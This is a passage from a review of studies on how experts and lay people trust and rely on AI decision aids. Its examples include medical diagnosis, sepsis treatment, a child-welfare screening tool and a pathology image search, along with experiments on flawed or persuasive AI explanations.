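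Asking doctors to think about whether to trust the AI doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024), ten physicians in Japan judged whether to trust an AI's diagnostic help in each of 20 cases, and judged correctly 61.5% of the time. Their own diagnoses were right in 41.5% of cases, against 46% for ten physicians in a control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the physicians judged the AI correctly, 54.5% of their diagnoses were right, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. That doesn't show that better calibration improves diagnosis, because a physician who understands a case is more likely both to diagnose it correctly and to recognize whether the AI is right.

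### Ten clinicians and very different responses

Group averages can hide large differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar in the UK to estimate the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Participants gave numerical estimates, so they could move partway towards the model's answer. They judged 65 images without help, 65 with the model's estimate (a range of about two weeks), and 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of scans from the model's training data. The stages were at least a day apart.

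The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates. It fell to 14.3 days when they also saw explanations, but this further drop was small enough to be due to chance. The model's own average error was 9.4 days. The share of the clinicians' estimates that fell within the model's range rose from 35% to 70% when they saw the model's estimates, and to 73% when they also saw explanations.

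The small change from 70% to 73% conceals very different responses:

| | Agreement with the model's estimate alone | Agreement once explanations were added |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 0 | 49% | 98% |
| Participant 1 | 29% | 37% |
| Participants 4 and 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Participant 8 | 97% | 69% |

Six participants made smaller errors with explanations, and four made larger ones. Participant 8 lost interest in the algorithm after seeing its explanations, stopped looking at its predictions, and made errors that were 4.4 days larger on average. Participant 1 complained that the explanations were sometimes "completely off" but improved by 7.1 days. Age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would improve, but those who improved tended to say afterwards that the explanations had helped them.

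Trust ratings didn't change reliably when the explanations appeared, and if anything they fell. Participants also became less comfortable with using such a model in their own practice, and their average agreement with the idea fell from 4.3 out of 5 before the study to 3.5 after.

The participants were experts in ultrasound but not in this task. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, and they are not trained to estimate age by eye. This probably made them more willing than the dermatologists to follow the model, since they had less reason to prefer their own answers. All participants went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement. With ten participants, the study can show that clinicians differ widely but not how common each response is.

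### Early errors and recovery

Everyone in Choudhury and colleagues' study saw four right recommendations before the first wrong one, so the study didn't test what happens when an aid starts badly. Nourani, King and Ragan had tested this earlier, in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020). They showed people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, with labels that supposedly came from an AI. The labels were right 47.5% of the time, almost the same rate as in Choudhury and colleagues' study. Some participants saw all 19 right labels first, and others saw all 21 wrong ones first. About half the participants had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and the rest knew little about insects.

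Whether the right or the wrong labels came first did not reliably affect the trust of the novices, who trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy, presumably because they couldn't spot many of the errors. Among the trained participants, those who saw the right labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. Trust started low among those who saw the wrong labels first, and mostly stayed low. Only 8 of these 27 people said their trust had gone up, although every label in the last part of the task was right. One of them noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system because its earlier mistakes had been "too scandalous".

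Expertise therefore made people quicker to lose trust in an inaccurate system and slow to trust it again after a bad start. Low trust was reasonable because the classifier was wrong more often than right. It would become a problem if the developers fixed the classifier and the experts kept ignoring it. A run of 21 straight errors is also an extreme test, and a year of coursework is much less training than a specialist receives.

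In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), participants, mostly psychology students, judged whether each of 300 images made of small squares was more blue or more orange, with recommendations from a computer. For one group, the recommendations were right 50% of the time in the first 50 trials and improved in steps to 100% in the last 50, but trust fell. For another group, whose system started at 70%, trust rose over the first four blocks of trials and then levelled off.

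Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that trust damaged by a very poor start may not recover when the system becomes more accurate. Their data complicate this, because in the first 50 trials people trusted the 50% accurate system more than the other group trusted the 70% accurate one. They had recruited the 70% group separately, so the groups may have differed from the outset. As the system that started at 50% improved, its users reported less and less trust in it but gave more correct answers, which suggests that they were using its advice.

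Isolated errors seem to do less lasting damage to trust. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (2024), Kahr, Rooks and colleagues had 208 people assess 14 legal cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. Trust fell after an error whether it came early or late, and then recovered quickly. Reliance fell only after early errors, and it recovered too. In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (2024), the same team had people estimate prison sentences for 20 criminal cases. Trust rose over the series when the AI was accurate, and reliance did not decline.

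These results are consistent if the amount of early failure matters as well as its timing. Kahr and colleagues' participants saw occasional errors from a system that otherwise worked well, while Nourani and colleagues' trained participants saw only errors in the first half of the task. Dhuliawala and colleagues' result fits this explanation less well, since they found that five confident errors lowered people's bets for the rest of a short session.

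There is little evidence on recovery among experts. In these experiments on timing, only Nourani and colleagues deliberately recruited people with training in the subject. Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), includes interviews with professionals about a planning tool they had used for years, but that study did not vary the tool's errors. Across the thesis, people became more tolerant of errors as they got to know a system, which Kahr warns may not always be appropriate.

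Nourani and colleagues suggest showing experts a selection of right and wrong outputs before they start work, so that a few unrepresentative cases on the first day don't settle their opinion of the system. They did not test this. The selection would have to reflect the system's real error rate, or it would also give experts a misleading first impression.

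## Experiments on wrong, missing and misleading explanations

An AI aid can give a wrong answer with no explanation, with reasoning that contains a mistake the user could find, or with reasoning that sounds right. These three cases affect trust and reliance differently. Most of the evidence comes from students and online workers, though a few experiments tested doctors and scientists.

### Wrong answers with no explanation

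Research on unexplained errors goes back to *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003). In three studies, students at Cameron University used an automated aid to help decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err.

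That sort of explanation describes the aid in general. For example, if users know that an aid tends to mistake shadows for soldiers, an odd error looks like a known weakness, not a sign that the aid is broken. They still don't know whether the aid is wrong about a given slide, so their higher trust may or may not be deserved. The explanation is most useful if they can recognise the cases it applies to, such as slides with heavy shadows.

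In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors lower trust because they clash with what the user expects. They had 218 German-speaking adults read the CVs of six job applicants. An algorithm scored each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100, and participants then gave their own score. Three of the algorithm's scores were accurate, judging by ratings from six psychology graduate students, and three were 40% too low.

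| | Accurate scores | Scores 40% too low |
|---|---|---|
| How unexpected the score was (1–5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust in the algorithm (1–5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Average gap between the participant's score and the algorithm's | 14.7 points | 26.9 points |

Participants' surprise statistically accounted for the whole difference in trust, but for only 5.3 of the 12.3 points by which the gap between their scores and the algorithm's widened. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people also anchor on the number they see, whether or not it surprises them. The gap is an awkward measure of reliance, because someone who ignored the algorithm and scored every applicant correctly would still be further from its wrong scores than from its right ones. Participants also answered the questions about surprise and trust together, so those who already distrusted the algorithm may have been more likely to call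 its scores unexpected.

A single error can affect trust if it is serious enough. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 online participants to imagine they were military operators or social-media moderators. Each person watched a simulated classifier label 14 images. Some saw no errors, and the rest saw one false alarm, in which the classifier flagged something harmless as dangerous. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

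Average trust was 2.72 when a severe error came last and 3.35 when a mild one did. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In the military version, a severe error at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error, while a mild one had no detectable effect. In the social-media version, none of the differences were statistically reliable.

It makes sense to trust a system less if its mistakes have worse consequences, even if it makes no more of them. The effect of timing is harder to justify, because the classifier was right about 13 of the 14 images wherever the error came in the sequence. But people who saw the error first saw 13 correct labels before rating their trust, while people who saw it last rated their trust straight afterwards. Kahr and colleagues found that trust recovered quickly after isolated errors, so the drop after a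 late error might have been brief too.

### Reasoning with a mistake in it

Half of Hunsicker and colleagues' participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and final grade, had raised or lowered the algorithm's score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One chart showed English skills counting against an applicant whose CV listed fluent English. The researchers expected people to compare the chart with the CV and find the error.

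People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't. They felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 out of 5, against 2.58), but they were no more surprised by its wrong scores and trusted it no less. About 40% of participants had experience selecting applicants, but this made no reliable difference to the results.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 American online workers one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI's chain of thought and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers started with sound reasoning and, for most participants, removed a necessary step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants said whether they saw an error in the reasoning, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and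 whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

Half the verdicts were "right", meaning that they matched the label that human annotators had given the situation.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Trust, right verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
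| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

Bad reasoning lowered trust, but the verdict mattered more. People trusted a system that contradicted itself but reached the right verdict (3.10) more than one that reasoned soundly but reached the wrong verdict (1.97). Trust had a correlation of 0.82 with agreeing with the verdict and −0.45 with reporting an error.

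The link between agreement and trust is partly reasonable. Participants saw only one case, and nobody can look up the answer to a moral question, so whether they agreed with the verdict was a large part of their evidence about the system. The question format probably strengthened the link, since agreement and trust were consecutive ratings on the same scale, while the question about errors had a yes-or-no answer.

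The table also suggests that a wrong verdict made people more suspicious without making them better at finding mistakes. When the verdict was wrong, they reported contradictions 27 points more often, but they also reported errors in sound reasoning 23 points more often.

Missing steps were the hardest flaw to find. Across both kinds of verdict, 39% of participants noticed them, compared with 69% for contradictions and 66% for invented details. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common flaw in reasoning that six AI models had produced on their own. When the researchers told another model to look specifically for missing steps, it caught 90% of them but also flagged half of the sound reasoning, so checking with a model is only a partial solution.

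People who missed a flaw in the reasoning trusted the system about as much (3.12) as people who saw sound reasoning (3.23). Trust averaged 1.99 among those who noticed a flaw. The researchers couldn't randomly assign people to notice flaws, and people who distrust AI may report more of them. Participants reported errors in 41% of cases when the reasoning used words such as "definitely" and in 47% when the wording was neutral, but trust was the same in both. People may well notice fewer mistakes in everyday use, because nobody asks them whether there is one before they decide.

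Some people notice contradictions without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional language model, Theta. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers had generated the text with real AI systems, and 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million.

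Participants accepted 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, 70% when it contradicted itself, and about 73% when there was no explanation. The contradictions seem to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect but done little more. The evidence is thin because it rests on three questions that may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Reasoning that sounds right

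Kim and colleagues also varied whether Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The last two columns below, calculated from the study's acceptance rates, show how many final answers would be correct if the AI were right half the time, as in the experiment, or 80% of the time.

| Theta's response | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Correct, AI right 50% | Correct, AI right 80% |
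|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Forty-five people wrote that they had overruled Theta when a source contradicted it. Others treated the presence of links as a sign of quality. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but that sign would be unreliable if the links were irrelevant or invented.

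When answers came without an explanation or sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. On such questions, the wrong answer often looks more plausible.

The last column assumes that people would accept answers from a more accurate AI at the same rates, which is uncertain. If they did, explanations would be about as useful as sources, because most of the answers that explanations persuaded people to accept would be right. The harm would come when the AI is wrong, which is when an employer or a hospital is counting on the human to catch the error.

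Xu, Hu and colleagues compared lay people with doctors in a study of skin diagnosis published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Zewe (2026) describes the design in an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while primary care physicians had the harder task of listing the diseases that might explain an image. The AI's prediction came either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: similar images, a heat map of the important regions, or a language model's account in plain English.

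The language model's explanations had the largest effect on lay people, whether the AI was right or wrong. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1% when it was wrong, compared with a 14.6% drop for a wrong prediction without an explanation. Lay people also often became more confident in their wrong answers, and Zewe reports that they found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

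If these figures are percentage points from the same starting accuracy, AI advice with a written explanation helps lay people overall only when the AI is right more than about 61% of the time. The AI in the study was right often enough to improve their accuracy overall.

Physicians improved most, by 25.8%, when they saw only the prediction, and by 17.7% when they also read a language model's explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the explanations reduced the improvement. DHInsights also reports that the explanations made physicians' confidence better match whether they were correct. Wrong advice did not lower their accuracy, even with a convincing explanation.

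Physicians and lay people did different tasks, so expertise may not explain the contrast between them. A comparison with medical students, who were given the physicians' task, is more informative. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an account from the lead author's department, reports that the students deferred more to wrong advice than experienced doctors did. Xu interprets this to mean that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

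The physicians also deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion, especially when it came with a language model's explanation. Many accept-or-reject interfaces show the suggestion first.

Other experiments have found that explanations help doctors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions, first with an AI's predictions alone and then with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to detecting disease and recognising its absence, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Individual results again varied, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same.

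Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats for a language model's explanations in an experiment with physicians. Physicians who saw step-by-step reasoning did 7.2% better than those who saw only the model's standard output and 9.7% better than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

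The case against persuasive explanations is therefore strong for lay people but unsettled for doctors. Specialists can check a step-by-step argument, but the benefit in these experiments was modest and probably depends on whether they form an opinion before seeing the argument.

### Lower trust without lower reliance

Making errors easier to find can reduce trust without changing what people do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool for asking a language model questions about scientific papers. It splits each answer into claims, matches them to claims and evidence in the papers, and marks unsupported claims and omissions. A simpler version shows only the source passage for each sentence, much as commercial chatbots do.

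Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used both versions. In each of two tasks, they had about 20 minutes to check and improve a 300-word AI-drafted text about papers on Mars exploration. Trust in the language model averaged 4.22 out of 7 with the simpler tool and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Reliance, measured as the similarity between the AI's draft and the final text, was 0.73 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 means no edits. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.313).

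These experts could rewrite the text freely, so an accept-or-reject interface can't explain why they left so much of it unchanged. Lack of time is a more likely reason. More than half mentioned the time limit, some complained that the system was slow, and one said they had relied on the AI more because they were in a hurry. Participants also found PaperTrail less usable than the simpler tool, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that learning to navigate it took attention away from editing.

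The study measured reliance by counting changed words, so a participant who corrected one false number would seem to rely on the AI almost completely, and one who rewrote accurate sentences to suit their taste would seem independent. PaperTrail checked the model's answers in the chat, not the draft that people were editing, so to act on their doubts, participants had to work out for themselves which sentences of the draft had similar faults. With only 26 people, the study could easily have missed a modest change in behaviour. Even so, Strong and colleagues' warning against inferring reliance from trust ratings seems to apply to falls in trust as well as rises.

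### When a visible mistake helps

A mistake in the AI's reasoning is a good reason to reject its answer only if such mistakes are much more common when the answer is wrong. Suppose that the AI chooses between two answers and is right with frequency p. Visible mistakes accompany a fraction m of its right answers and a fraction n of its wrong ones. A user who would otherwise accept everything decides to reject every answer that comes with a visible mistake. This corrects (1 − p) × n of all decisions and spoils p × m of them, so it improves accuracy only if

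n / m > p / (1 − p)

If the AI is right 80% of the time, a visible mistake in its explanation justifies rejecting its answer only if such mistakes are more than four times as common in its wrong answers as in its right ones. If it is right 95% of the time, they must be more than 19 times as common. A flawed explanation therefore justifies outright rejection less often as the AI becomes more accurate.

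In Kim and colleagues' materials, only wrong answers came with contradictions, so anyone who rejected an answer for contradicting itself was correct. Park and colleagues instead put flaws into the reasoning for right and wrong verdicts equally often, so a flaw was no evidence about the verdict. Contradictions in their experiment lowered participants' agreement with right verdicts from 5.86 to 4.62, but with wrong verdicts only from 2.54 to 2.45. Agreement with wrong verdicts had little room to fall, but visible mistakes still mainly reduced agreement with the AI when it was right.

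Before showing users a model's reasoning, developers could measure how often the reasoning contains noticeable mistakes when the prediction is right and when it is wrong. They would have to measure each kind of mistake separately, since a contradiction about the deciding fact is probably a stronger sign of a wrong prediction than an invented background detail.

Experts can also look at the case again, an option the formula leaves out. If a second look is quick and the expert can judge the case independently, it is worthwhile even when a mistake in the explanation is only weak evidence against the answer. The NASA researchers were able to judge independently but had little time, and lay people with time to look at a mole again lack the training to judge it. In both situations, a visible mistake can lower trust without improving the decision.

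Similarly, seeing an error helps users calibrate their trust in the system as a whole if it shows them where the system is weak, or if they see enough of its other answers to judge how common errors are. The students in Dzindolet and colleagues' study learned that the aid made errors, but unless they knew why, they couldn't tell which of its other answers to doubt.

An accept-or-reject interface doesn't let an expert discard a faulty finding and keep the diagnosis, which is sometimes the best response. In experiments with concept bottleneck models, wrongly detected concepts have led users to reject correct predictions.

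## Interviews and field studies of experts using AI advice

At work, experts can usually do more with AI advice than accept or reject it. They can follow part of it, delay acting on it, or, in medicine, examine the patient again. Interviews and workplace records capture these responses, which most experiments don't allow, but this evidence can't establish that a particular feature of an AI aid caused experts to rely on the aid more appropriately.

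### Taking part of a recommendation

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians at an American hospital system how they would treat four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The cases came from real hospital records. For each patient, clinicians decided whether to increase, reduce or leave unchanged the intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), while explaining their thinking aloud.

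The clinicians treated one patient without AI and three with recommendations from a model that had learned from past records which treatments tended to precede survival. The model sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends one of 25 dose combinations for the next four hours.

Clinicians chose the course the AI recommended for both treatments 42% of the time when they saw the recommendation and 33% of the time when they didn't. Much of the agreement would therefore probably have occurred anyway. For two of the four patients, the AI recommended what most of the senior doctors chose without its help.

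The clinicians' spoken comments show more clearly how the AI affected them. Sivaraman and colleagues used these comments to divide the clinicians into four groups. The partial-use column below is what remains after subtracting the other two kinds of decision.

| How clinicians used the advice | Clinicians | Decisions the AI did not affect | Decisions that used part of the advice | Decisions changed to match all of it |
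|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiated with it | 12 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Took all of it or none | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Always took at least part | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **24** | **45** | **15** | **12** |

About 30 of the 72 decisions matched the AI completely, but clinicians had changed their minds to match it in only 12. In another 15, they used part of the advice. One clinician didn't object to a vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Another already agreed with the overall plan and was glad to take the exact dose from the AI. A third was about to follow advice to start a vasopressor, noticed that the patient had received no fluids, and decided to give some too. With an accept-or-reject interface, any of them could reasonably have accepted or rejected the advice.

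Some clinicians may also have moved away from the usual treatment after seeing the AI's advice without adopting the treatment it recommended, though the numbers are too small to be sure. Clinicians made the same choice as most of the senior doctors 63% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with it. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from the senior doctors' choice, only 6 fully matched the AI's recommendation.

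Some of the negotiation responded to faults in this particular model. It planned four hours ahead, while doctors treating an unstable patient want to reassess sooner. Its fluid doses were also oddly small, and one doctor compared 75 millilitres over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Clinicians might negotiate less with a better model.

Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance when there is no known right answer. This is plausible, since the negotiators could override part of the advice for a specific reason and keep the rest. But the study can't test this view, because nobody knows which treatment would have been best for these patients. Combining the AI's fluid recommendation with the doctor's choice of vasopressor can also produce a treatment that neither had proposed.

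Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when a chart explained which measurements had mattered most than when they saw only text, but their decisions matched the advice about as often. They all saw the text-only version first, so some of the increase in ratings may be due to growing familiarity with the tool.

### When clinicians want an explanation

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed a mock-up of a decision aid to 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. The mock-up displayed a patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer controls the virus. One participant would open the explanation only if the AI's estimate clashed with their own sense of the patient. Wu and colleagues present this as a general pattern, but they quote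 only that participant to support it.

Others wanted an explanation to help them decide what to do. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from being unable to get around, they would deal with that first. Another had little use for a risk score alone, because they could already judge the risk from the amount of virus in the patient's blood.

Clinicians would save time by opening explanations only when they disagree with the AI, but this can't expose mistakes that they and the AI share. Such mistakes were common among the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment.

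Explanations can also disagree with each other. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care. The researchers showed them alerts that correctly predicted, up to eight hours ahead, that two patients would deteriorate. Each alert came with two lists of the three main reasons for it, produced by different methods. For one patient, one list began with the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm, and the other left it out. For the second patient, both lists included the vital sign that had triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

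The conflict didn't worry the clinicians much, as long as the alert was right. One nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because it was up to staff to find out what was wrong with the patient. That is reasonable for an alert that mainly sends someone to the bedside, but it would be less reasonable in the HIV clinic, where the explanation might determine whether a patient gets help with transport or a different drug.

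Rahman and colleagues showed clinicians only correct alerts, so they couldn't find out how clinicians respond when explanations of a false alarm conflict, which is when the conflict might be a useful warning. They also conclude that explanations matter less as clinicians get used to a system. This is believable, but it is a forecast, because they interviewed each participant only once, about a prototype, and none had used AI-driven decision support at work.

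In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), five psychologists tried out a model for a Danish online clinic. Their job includes reading applicants' questionnaires and deciding who goes on to an interview. The model predicts which of four treatments suits an applicant, plots how certain the prediction is, and lists the answers that count for and against it.

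The psychologists used the model on four invented patients. One had low scores on every questionnaire but had answered that he had a phobia. Several psychologists missed that answer until the model drew attention to it.

One psychologist who disagreed with a prediction said this didn't make them trust the model less. Kelly and colleagues describe such disagreements as suspending trust without ending it. Still, much of the trust seems to have come from agreement. Another psychologist said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", then wondered whether both might be wrong. This concern was reasonable because the model had learned from treatment choices made by the clinic's own psychologists, so it would tend to agree with them even where their usual choice was mistaken.

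The psychologists were willing to let the model send clear cases to an interview, but not to let it reject anyone or make a diagnosis. Besides protecting patients, this rule would help staff learn how good the model is, because interviewers can discover mistaken referrals, but mistaken rejections would probably go unnoticed. Unnecessary interviews are still a problem, though. One psychologist described patients opening up for an hour and then being turned away for a reason they had already written in their application, in a free-text section that the model doesn't read.

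Clinicians in several of these studies had, or wanted, information that the AI lacked. Eleven of the intensive-care clinicians would have gone to the bedside to learn more, for example by raising the patient's legs to see how the body responds to extra fluid. HIV staff wanted the tool to consider housing, money and family support, and the psychologists wanted it to read patients' own words. With an accept-or-reject interface, an expert can use such information only by overriding the AI. Letting experts enter the information might work better, but these interviews can't show whether that would improve the predictions or whether experts give the information too much weight.

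### Inspecting a prediction without being able to change it

AICare, a system used in Chinese hospitals, lets clinicians examine a prediction but not correct it. It plots a patient's risk over time, such as a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year. Clinicians can select any visit to see the test results behind the estimate, search a ranked list of risk factors, and read a language model's summary.

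Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, the AI copilot described in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, with 16 people, including doctors, nurses and medical students. Thirteen worked in kidney medicine and three in obstetrics, where the task was to predict premature birth. Each person judged the risk for five past patients with AICare and five with an ordinary record of the same kind of data. Nine people did the AICare cases first, and the other seven did them second.

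The researchers compared accuracy for only eight of the kidney clinicians. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| | Ordinary record | AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, all 16 people (1–5) | 3.29 | 3.71 |
| Mental workload, all 16 people (0–100) | 47.5 | 41.6 |
| Correct judgements, 8 kidney clinicians | 25 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Correct judgements, 5 "senior" clinicians | 14 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
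| Correct judgements, 3 "junior" clinicians | 11 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

The changes in confidence and workload were statistically significant, but the fall in the error rate from 37.5% to 27.5%, a difference of four decisions, was not (p = 0.62). Higher confidence is helpful if people had been too unsure of correct judgements but harmful if they became surer of wrong ones. Researchers would need to measure confidence separately for correct and wrong judgements to tell which happened.

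Screen recordings of 12 participants suggest that seniors and juniors used AICare differently. The nine seniors inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as the three juniors. Seniors took slightly longer per case with AICare than without it, and juniors were faster, but neither difference was reliable. Zhu and colleagues conclude that experts challenge the AI's reasoning, while novices use it as a framework for their own. If so, novices may be both more at risk of accepting a wrong prediction and less likely to use the tool to check it.

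The data are weak evidence on this point. Someone may move a cursor over a graph because they are suspicious, curious or having difficulty reading it. The groups are also hard to interpret, because Zhu and colleagues define juniors as people with five years' experience or less, but only one of the eight clinicians in the accuracy comparison fits that definition.

The interviews are more informative about how inspection affects trust. One doctor normally concentrated on albumin and potassium, and seeing that the AI gave weight to sodium and a hormone made her think more broadly. A chief physician noticed that the written summary mentioned digestive disease although the patient's data had a value of zero for it, and said that doctors can't trust a conclusion that contradicts common sense. She had no way to remove the mistake and get a new summary.

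### Overriding wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The studies above used past cases, invented patients or mock-ups, so nobody's decision affected a patient. Records from a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, show what trained staff did when making real decisions about which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be removed from home or reported again. If the risk of removal is high enough, the tool flags the case, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate it.

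A technical fault then caused the tool to calculate some scores from wrong data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with the scores they saw and the decisions they made.

Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. They overrode the rest, even though doing so took extra effort. They could therefore tell mistaken flags from correct ones to some extent.

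The staff did better when scores were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Among these investigated families, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low and 15% of the others. This suggests that the staff had picked out children who needed help, although there is no such follow-up for families they decided not to investigate.

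Staff were less successful with scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Experts may therefore catch errors in one direction and miss them in the other.

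The hotline staff could resist a wrong score without noticing it was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's records, where the data were correct. If they gave some weight to that information and some to the score, their decisions would follow the correct score more closely than those of someone relying only on the score shown. They did take the tool into account, since after it was introduced they investigated more of the highest-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

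De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that access to the records and experience of making these decisions before the tool existed both helped the staff. Both explanations are plausible, but every worker in the study had the records, so there was no comparison group without them. People who start the job after the tool arrives may never develop the same independent judgement.

The study measured how staff resisted errors caused by a computing fault. These are easier to resist than ordinary prediction errors because staff could find the right information in the records the tool had misread. If a model works as intended but is wrong about a particular family, the records may mislead staff too. The study's "correct" score is only the score the tool was designed to give, so it could still be wrong about a child.

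### Giving pathologists control of an image search

*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt to give experts more control. Pathologists sometimes compare a difficult tissue sample with images of earlier cases. A search algorithm can find similar images, but it may match them on a feature irrelevant to the diagnosis. The researchers built SMILY, a search tool that lets pathologists correct this by selecting the part of the image that matters, marking good examples among the results, or moving a slider to see more or less of a named feature.

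The sliders work by arithmetic on images. The algorithm represents each image as a point in a space with many dimensions, where similar images lie close together. To make a slider for fused glands, which help to distinguish two grades of prostate cancer, the researchers took images that two pathologists had labelled and found the direction that leads from images without fused glands to images with them. If q is the point for the pathologist's image and v is that direction, setting the slider to 0.5 moves the search to

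q + 0.5 × v

and the tool returns the images nearest to the new point. About 20 labelled images were enough to find nearly the same direction as the full set. In a blind comparison covering four features, pathologists rated the presence of the requested feature at 5.4 out of 7 with the sliders and 2.6 without.

Twelve pathologists then assessed six prostate images each, three with SMILY and three with an ordinary image search.

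| Average rating (1–7) | Ordinary search | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Trust: the system is capable | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Trust: the system is benevolent | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Would use it in practice | 2.7 | 5.6 |

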